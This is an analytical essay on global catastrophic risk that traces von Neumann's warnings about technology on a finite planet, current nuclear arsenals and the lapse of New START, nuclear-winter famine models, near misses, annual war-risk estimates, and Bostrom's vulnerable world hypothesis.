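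Von Neumann called banning dangerous inventions a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences were so intertwined that only stopping all technological progress would work in the long run. Military secrecy, which tries to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest, succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if countries had already settled their main conflicts. Most important, in his view, industrial civilisation valued invention too highly to accept a ban, even after the recent world wars.

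Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that fear would be enough, since the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted barely twenty years. That left a long series of small, correct decisions, along with new political institutions whose form nobody could yet predict. He noted that humanity had survived similar tests before and that the qualities it needed were "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

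That is a weak remedy for the danger he describes. If one mistake can be decisive, leaders have to make a long series of decisions without error. Leaders who face 100 dangerous decisions and get each one right 99 per cent of the time have only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right. His advice is more reassuring if most mistakes are recoverable, but he doubted that because of the speed of modern weapons.

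### What happened by 1980

Von Neumann expected the crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. Nuclear danger did grow. The world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from a few thousand to more than 50,000, France and China built weapons, India tested a nuclear device, and the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers close to war. But the superpowers never fought each other directly, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in war during those years.

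This outcome is weak evidence of how large the danger was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for 25 years. The forecast is also hard to test because von Neumann refused to say when or how the crisis would end.

Von Neumann's technological forecasts were mixed. Computers spread and improved enormously, as he expected. But nobody could control the climate, and energy did not become free. Nuclear reactors supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 1980, and oil cost far more than in 1955.

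The prediction about unstable nations proved the least accurate. Fazal (2022) calculates in *The Return of Conquest?* that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states then as now. Since 1945 such disappearances have been rare, even though states have become harder to defend in the sense von Neumann meant.

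States also did not keep growing. Lake and O'Mahony (2004), in *The Incredible Shrinking State*, found that the average state nearly doubled in size between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the twentieth century. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, use the same data to show that average size halved during that century. They attribute this mainly to nationalism, which broke up empires, while Lake and O'Mahony emphasise the spread of small democracies and open trade. The data leave out colonies, so they understate the size of the European empires before 1914 and their losses afterwards.

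A defender of von Neumann could reply that the relevant unit is no longer the state. Luxembourg cannot defend itself, but it belongs to NATO and the European Union. *Globalization and Political Structure* presents an economic model that gives one reason why states might form such unions. As opportunities for trade grow, countries at first expand to remove borders that get in the way. Later they form international unions, which remove the same barriers without conquest and make smaller countries viable. The argument from a finite planet is therefore incomplete, because von Neumann's safety valve consisted of both territory and political integration, and the size of the Earth limits only the territory.

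### Deterrence and treaties as substitutes for room

Von Neumann had good reasons in 1955 to doubt that deterrence would be stable. Researchers at RAND, an institute that advised the US Air Force, warned in the 1950s that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* concluded that existing plans were not an adequate basis for deterrence. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* warned that a country that can hurt its enemy only by striking first will be "trigger happy".

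Submarines changed this from 1960, when the United States began keeping nuclear missiles at sea, where an enemy could not easily find them. The Soviet Union later did the same. A country no longer had to stop an attack within minutes if it could retaliate afterwards. In effect, the oceans provided some of the room that the land no longer could. But deterrence works only on leaders who know who attacked them and want to avoid retaliation. It offers much less protection against false alarms, and none against a technology that does harm by accident.

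The political scientist John Herz changed his mind in a similar way. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he argued that air power and nuclear weapons had destroyed the territorial state's ability to protect its people. He retracted some of this in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968).

Political rules helped too. Fazal credits the decline of conquest largely to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United Nations Charter wrote into law. The norm took hold partly because the Second World War and nuclear weapons gave the great powers reason to avoid another major war, and partly because trade gave countries access to resources without conquest. Unlike an ocean, a norm can disappear when powerful states stop respecting it. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, judges that this norm is crumbling and cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the leading example.

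Treaties have a mixed record. In 1977 countries began signing a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which covers the climatic warfare von Neumann feared. They probably found it easy to agree because nobody had an effective weapon of that kind. The 1972 convention against biological weapons fits his pessimism much better, since the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But nearly every country has phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government forcing them to. Cheap substitutes existed, and cheating brought no military advantage. His case against bans therefore seems strong for technologies that help win wars, but too sweeping for others.

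Remedies can also spread across a connected planet. In 1980, the last year of his forecast, the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated after a worldwide campaign that both superpowers supported.

### Whether space could provide new room

Von Neumann did not discuss settling other planets, but his reasoning suggests that the extra land would not help for long. Mars has about as much surface as the Earth has dry land. If the area that technology needed doubled every 25 years, a rate chosen only for illustration, settling Mars would delay the shortage of room by 25 years.

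Settlements could help in a different way, by restoring isolation. People on Mars would be out of reach of a pandemic or nuclear winter on Earth, and a rocket attack would take months to arrive instead of half an hour. Harmful software could still reach them by radio within minutes. The settlers would have to make their own food, medicines and spare parts indefinitely, because a colony that relied on supplies from Earth would die soon after Earth's civilisation collapsed.

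A self-sustaining settlement in space is not close. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but usually only about seven people at a time, and they depend on regular deliveries. In 2016 Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would take 40 to 100 years from the first voyage. He has an obvious interest in being optimistic. Nobody has yet made that voyage, so even on his estimate space offers no protection for the next few decades.

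The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks expansion into space would make matters worse. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that the use of space as a corridor for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely, and that colonies would bring severe dangers of their own. According to *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, he compares orbit to the "utility room" of a crowded apartment building because so much of the world's communication depends on satellites. The reviewer adds that a Pentagon official thought attacks on satellites during a conventional war between the United States and China were the most likely trigger for a nuclear war.

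Deudney accepts some activity in space, but Boston Review notes that his approach would put off colonising Mars for now. A reply in The Space Review objects that he never compares the threats he lists in a world with settlements and a world without them. The objection is fair, since missiles already cross space and would do so even if nobody ever left Earth. His evidence is stronger on weapons in orbit than on distant colonies, which do not exist.

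### What remains without nuclear weapons

Von Neumann presented nuclear weapons as the climax of a longer trend, and part of his argument holds without them. Mackinder described a closed world 41 years before Hiroshima. If both were right, rapid technological change would be harder to absorb on a full planet even if nobody had built a bomb. The argument therefore supports the historical comparison with fire or steam better than the unarmed-world comparison, because much of the danger it describes comes from geography, regardless of which weapons exist.

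The claim that a war could be over before anyone devised a countermeasure depends much more on nuclear weapons. Conventional bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people in the Second World War, but the campaign against Germany lasted for years, and both sides kept adapting their defences. Without weapons of mass destruction, von Neumann's reasoning implies wars and crises that spread across the world, which are far less severe than human extinction.

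Climate change partly fits von Neumann's argument. It is global, it comes from useful technology, and the world has warmed by more than two degrees Fahrenheit since the late nineteenth century. But the warming has taken decades, so governments have had time to respond, even if they have used it badly. An engineered virus would fit his argument more closely, since it could come from the same research as vaccines and reach most countries within weeks.

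## How much destruction the world can already cause

When von Neumann wrote, the world had a few thousand nuclear warheads. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted about 12,187 in January 2026, according to its summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at air bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, so their crews could launch them within minutes.

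The United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. The country figures come from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026):

| Country | Available for use | Of which deployed | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 225 |
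| India | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none listed | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | none listed | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | none listed | 60 |

Nobody outside government knows the exact numbers of warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) base their estimates mainly on what they can observe of each country's forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. In a separate count for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the number of deployed warheads at 3,912, which was SIPRI's figure for the year before. A difference of 100 warheads would not change in practice what a war could do.

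The world has far fewer nuclear warheads than it did at the Cold War peak. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but with 1,000 warheads it would still have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now.

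### The end of New START

Since 5 February 2026, no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. SIPRI's deployed figures are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

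President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, and President Trump turned him down. A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the Americans did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. Trump wants any new treaty to include China, but China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

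The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated the old statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. The five long-recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms limits.

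The treaty's end probably changes the chance of war more than the damage a war would do, because both countries could already destroy each other's cities many times over. It also removed the best public source of data on their forces, and governments that know less about a rival's weapons tend to assume the worst.

### How burning cities could cause a famine

The blast, heat and local fallout of a nuclear war would do most of their harm in and near the countries at war. Smoke from burning cities might also cause nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness that could threaten people everywhere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, traces this process from the first fires to the effects on harvests.

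The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites dry material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a fast-rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki.

The column carries soot upwards, and the effect on the climate depends mostly on how high the soot gets. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years. Because soot is dark, it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Winds spread it around the world.

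With smoke in the air, less sunlight then reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops get less light, less water and a shorter growing season, and a single summer frost can kill them. As the smoke cleared, the damaged ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light.

Scientists have observed parts of this sequence, though nobody has seen a hundred modern cities burn. After large forest fires in British Columbia in 2017, satellites tracked smoke that rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun heated it. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 dimmed the sun with sulphur particles, and harvests failed in Europe and New England the following summer.

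### From soot to deaths

The best-known estimate of the resulting famine comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between the United States and Russia. They used the simulated weather to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, the growth of pasture and the catch of sea fish, and from these how many people each country could feed.

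| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 0.26 billion |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 0.93 billion |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

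In the US–Russian case, calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90 per cent within three or four years. The resulting famine kills about 15 times as many people as the weapons, and most of its victims live in countries that took no part in the war.

The last column counts the people left without food in the model. The model assumes that countries stop trading food, that their stocks run out after a year, and that each country gives some of its people just enough to survive and the others nothing. It also assumes that farmers do not switch to hardier crops and that nobody turns to new food sources, such as farmed seaweed or edible bacteria raised on natural gas. These assumptions make the toll too high if governments cooperate. But the model also leaves out fallout, ultraviolet damage and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would raise the toll.

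The larger wars are also hard to fight with today's weapons. In the last scenario, 4,400 warheads hit cities, more than all nine nuclear-armed countries together have deployed. India and Pakistan together have about 360, so they could not fight the 500-warhead war. By outside estimates, most of their weapons are also well below 100 kilotons. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* correctly presents the figure of 5 billion as a worst case.

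### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree most fiercely about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 nuclear weapons of 15 kilotons each. They modelled the fires to estimate how much soot would reach the stratosphere, rather than assuming an amount, and used a suburban part of Atlanta as the target. In the simulation, the fires produced a few million tonnes of soot, but little of it rose high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long, and the effect on the climate was small.

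Robock and two colleagues objected that an Atlanta suburb has far less to burn than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city, so the model never produced a firestorm. They also pointed out that the simulation covered less than an hour. Reisner's team replied that adding fuel did not change their conclusion.

Later work suggests that each side is right under different conditions. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, varied the amount of fuel in simulations. Rain removed the soot within weeks when there was little fuel, but when there was a lot, the smoke from 100 firestorms dimmed the sun for about four years, which is serious but much shorter than Robock's group had predicted. In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that moisture also matters, because water vapour condensing in a rising plume releases heat that can carry the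 smoke into the stratosphere. Models that assume dry air will therefore tend to underestimate how high the smoke rises.

The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the two camps. In its view, scientists understand the climate's response relatively well but know much less about how wars would unfold, how cities would burn and how societies would react. Each uncertain step adds to the uncertainty of the next. The committee suggests four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumes that a country would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It recommends that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades.

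A famine of historic size is very likely if tens of millions of tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, but it is not known whether a real war would put that much there. The amount depends largely on which targets the attackers choose, because warheads that hit missile silos in open country would start far smaller fires than warheads that hit city centres.

### Devastation, lasting collapse and extinction

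A large war between the United States and Russia would very probably count as civilizational devastation in Bostrom's sense. Xia and colleagues' worst case has 360 million direct deaths, well short of his threshold of about 1.2 billion, so reaching it depends on the famine that follows. In their table, the number of people without food passes 1.2 billion somewhere between 16 and 27 million tonnes of soot, so the war would cross the threshold even if it produced only a fifth of the soot they assume. With little soot, the war could still meet Bostrom's economic test, because North America, Europe and Russia account for roughly half of world output and most other countries depend on trade with them.

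The case is much weaker for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Such a war would kill tens of millions of people, but it would devastate the world only if the higher soot estimates are right.

The risk of a lasting collapse is harder to assess because there has never been a worldwide collapse to study. Optimists point out that if 99 per cent of people died, about 83 million would remain, roughly as many as lived on Earth in the first millennium BC. The survivors would have seeds from thousands of years of plant breeding, refined metal in the ruins, and libraries. The philosopher William MacAskill used such points in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that civilisation would probably recover. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s, though it had an intact country around it to send help.

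Pessimists reply that farming began independently in several parts of the world but industry began only once, so nobody knows how likely it is to begin again. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have burnt much of the coal, oil and gas that was easiest to reach. The science writer Lewis Dartnell concluded in 2015 that charcoal and water power could drive a second, slower industrial revolution. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. A good deal of surface coal also remains, although another century of mining may use it up.

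The optimists seem to have the stronger argument about physical resources. It is less clear that the survivors would rebuild good institutions, and a world that recovered its industry under permanent tyranny would still have suffered an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Nobody has found a convincing way to estimate how likely that outcome is.

The evidence that a nuclear war could cause extinction is weakest of all. No published simulation has shown one killing everyone. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, Australia can still feed its people because its wheat tolerates the cooling. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have identified several other islands, including New Zealand and Iceland, where people might survive a nuclear winter. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked with Robock on the 150-million-tonne case, how likely it was to kill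 everyone. Oman put the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. This is one expert's judgement, and it may not account for violence among desperate survivors. Still, people who believe that existing nuclear weapons could cause extinction have to explain how the last few million people would die in places that nobody had reason to bomb.

### Engineered pathogens and extreme climate change

Disease could reach places that missiles would not. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which arose naturally, killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people. Laboratories can also make a dangerous virus more dangerous. In 2011, two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In 1979, anthrax accidentally leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

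Nobody has demonstrated a pathogen able to kill most of humanity. It would have to be extremely lethal and contagious, spread before anyone noticed it, and reach remote groups whose members differ in their resistance. The myxoma virus that Australia released in 1950 killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, yet rabbits survived, grew more resistant and multiplied again. Amphibians have fared worse, with one international team blaming a single fungal disease for the presumed extinction of about 90 species, although other researchers have questioned that count. A devastating engineered pandemic is therefore plausible, but it remains conjecture that one could cause human extinction.

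Extreme climate change is a slower danger. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century. That would kill many people and might destabilise some states, but it would leave most land habitable. The evidence for more extreme warming is much thinner. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, a common type of ocean cloud broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 parts per million, adding roughly 8°C of warming. Today's level is about 430, and the simulation represented only a small patch of atmosphere in detail. Some people would probably survive near the poles even after that much warming, so climate change looks more likely to contribute to wars and famines than to end humanity directly.

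### What the near misses show

The danger the arsenals pose in any given year depends on the chance that someone uses them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so much of the evidence about that chance comes from occasions when one nearly did.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb or invade the island. They did not know that Soviet troops there already had about 100 smaller nuclear warheads, some meant for use against an invasion. On 27 October, American crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Witnesses described this decades later,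 and their versions differ.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar had detected none. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the alarm because the satellite system registered it as rocket flames. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so the common claim that he saved the world may be too strong.

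These cases show that leaders can be badly wrong about facts on which a war depends, and that safety has sometimes rested on a few people's judgement. They do not show how likely war was. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at at least one in three, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had sat in the same meetings, later put it at no more than one in a hundred.

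The number of near misses gives a rough check. In 2014 Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London institute, listed 13 occasions since 1962 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of avoiding war all 13 times would have been about 1 in 200. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance, it would have been about 1 in 2. So either the typical near miss was much less dangerous than Kennedy thought Cuba was, or the world has been very lucky. This calculation is limited because governments may have hidden other incidents, and the known ones were not equally serious.

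Each time, a person or a second sensor caught the error, which some analysts see as proof that safeguards work. They are partly right, but the safeguards differed every time, and some, like Arkhipov's presence on that submarine, were due to chance.

### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, used past crises to estimate the risk in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like Cuba, or 0.06 a year, and took the chance that such an event does lead to one as a third. He then guessed that a crisis of that kind leads to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50 per cent of the time, and that such use leads to full-scale war 10 to 50 per cent of the time. His lowest estimate is therefore

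$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$$

or 0.02 per cent a year, and his highest is 0.5 per cent. History supplies the first two numbers, though from very few cases. The last two are judgements, and they account for the whole 25-fold range.

Other researchers have simply asked people. Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed security experts in 2005, and the median answer was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. None came. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests how well people predict, specialists gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while practised forecasters gave 1 per cent. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and there the specialists said 8 per cent and the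 forecasters 4. Spread evenly over the years, these answers compare as follows:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% (specialists), 0.05% (forecasters) |
| Persuasion Tournament | More than a tenth of humanity dead | 0.11% (specialists), 0.05% (forecasters) |

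The historical record is compatible with all of these, and we can hardly tell from it whether the yearly chance is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Over a century, a yearly chance of 1 per cent becomes 63 per cent, and one of 0.1 per cent becomes about 10 per cent.

The estimates diverge most on extinction. Combining Hellman's highest figure with Oman's highest gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million, which is below even the most optimistic bound on natural extinction risk. The tournament's forecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 at 0.074 per cent, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, and its specialists put it at 0.55 per cent, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. The two groups had months to argue and still ended far apart. Nobody has yet described in detail the sequence of events that would justify the higher figures.

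## How new technology can spread or set off destructive power

Near misses and expert forecasts concern existing weapons. A new technology could add to the danger by enabling more people to cause mass destruction, or by giving states that already can a stronger reason to do so. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes both possibilities, and political scientists have built bargaining models of the second.

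### A nuclear bomb anyone could build

Bostrom thinks humanity has mainly been lucky not to invent a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, because nobody has been especially careful about what to invent. As an example of bad luck, he imagines Szilard discovering in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers that nuclear weapons can be made from common materials such as glass and batteries. He would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would work out what it was hiding, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. Once the secret was out, the authorities could ban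 glass and seize batteries, but broken panes would lie around for decades. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more of them.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices, so energy costs would not rule out a weapon of that power. The main expense is the materials, which nobody could have known before studying the physics.

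The fact that no easy catastrophe has happened by chance doesn't show that one is impossible. Nielsen argues that chance produces only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. His argument is not evidence that an easy weapon exists, though. The rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. He sees a continuum of positions between the two, and nobody has a good way to measure where the real world falls.

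### The semi-anarchic world and its vulnerabilities

The easy bomb would be so destructive partly because of how the world is governed. Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose it. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Most act largely from self-interest, but a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be more than 8,300 in a world of 8.3 billion.

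According to Bostrom's hypothesis, the world would have to leave this condition to avoid devastation. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

The easy bomb is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. How easy it has to be depends on how much harm each attack does. If five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, terrorists might destroy some cities, but most would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success would be enough. Some groups have already had the motive. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained chemists, sought both nuclear and biological weapons, but ended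 up releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The cult lacked skill, so a technology that supplied it would remove an important barrier.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to cause destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike" in a Cold War where both sides could easily track missile submarines, one nuclear explosion could disable other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would survive mostly unharmed. Even if neither side wanted a war, each would have a reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to.

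In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm. In Bostrom's "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so emissions expected to cause about 3°C of warming cause 15 or 20°C instead. Ordinary self-interest could be enough to bring this about. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people might take part in something this destructive if it saved each of them less than 1 per cent of their income.

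In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology causes catastrophe by accident. In the hypothetical "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two kinds of lithium would not contribute.

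Of these four examples, only the safe first strike depends on existing weapons. An easy bomb, a very sensitive climate or an unlucky experiment could devastate even a world with no nuclear arsenals. Existing arsenals might still make an easy bomb worse, since a government that lost a city to an anonymous attacker might blame a rival and retaliate. But most of the hypothesis supports a broader worry about powerful technology in a weakly governed world more than it supports the claim that today's arsenals are what makes rapid change dangerous.

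### Where speed matters

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what happens if technological development continues for long enough, whatever its speed. A society that invents slowly will still reach a technology that by default destroys civilization, if one is possible. Slower invention would not by itself make the world less vulnerable, though it would delay the disaster, and Bostrom notes that many people would prefer that.

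The speed of technological change affects whether the world is ready for its dangers. A dangerous technique may at first require specialised equipment and training, so several years may pass before an average person can use it. During those years governments could screen laboratory staff and prepare other defences. Treaties take longer because governments have to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up a way to enforce it, and a single reluctant country can delay the process for decades.

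Suppose a treaty takes 20 years to arrange and there are 5 years' warning of a new technology. Slowing the technology's development to a quarter of its speed would stretch the warning to 20 years. But some warnings may be far shorter. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. No plausible slowdown would turn a week into 20 years, so only preparations made beforehand would help in that case.

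A general speed-up can also bring defences forward. If a dangerous technology arrives 10 years before its remedy, and the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a year until then, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If both develop twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 5 years and the risk to about 5 per cent. Bostrom therefore favours changing the order of inventions, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers and speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter if the danger lasts until defences are in place.

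### Could better defences be enough?

Technology improves defences as well as weapons, but defences can take too long to deploy. Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and manufacturing then took most of the year, and regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. A faster-spreading and deadlier virus could have killed a large part of humanity by then.

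Bostrom agrees that a new defence can end a period of vulnerability, but he argues that some weapons may have no affordable defence, even when technology is fully mature. This limited claim seems right, since past success against other dangers is little evidence that we could defend against a weapon nobody has thought of yet. Nielsen adds that markets produce too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it.

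Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Engineers build new technologies on older ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possible paths in advance and avoid developing the "black balls", the technologies that would destroy civilisation. He compares this to a mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without checking every part. The comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because mechanics have repaired many similar cars and nobody has mapped a technology before its basic science existed. Bostrom also accepts that inventions give some clues about what they will lead to. A public map would itself be dangerous, because it would show the easiest ways to destroy civilisation to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would want to do so.

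### Surveillance and world government

The policing and global governance Bostrom has in mind would go far beyond anything that exists today. States would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone preparing an attack, and a global authority would have to deal with states that refused to cooperate. He imagines everyone wearing a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and pass the footage to human officers. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

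Such a system could itself cause a catastrophe. A government that could detect every conspiracy would be very hard to overthrow, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Bostrom replies that states could build the surveillance system in advance but barely use it until an emergency, and could require several independent bodies to give permission before anyone looked at the recordings. He also suggests that a system designed in a calm period might be safer than one that frightened governments put together after losing several cities. This last reply is persuasive only if such a crisis is fairly likely. Risking tyranny to prevent devastation is also a worse trade than it first appears,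 because Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity would recover, while a tyranny with perfect surveillance might last forever.

Bostrom doubts that it is safe to wait until a particular danger becomes visible before acting. He points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that they were in danger of annihilation and still achieved only limited disarmament over several decades. He concedes that a greater danger might have produced more cooperation, but considers that a shaky basis for hope.

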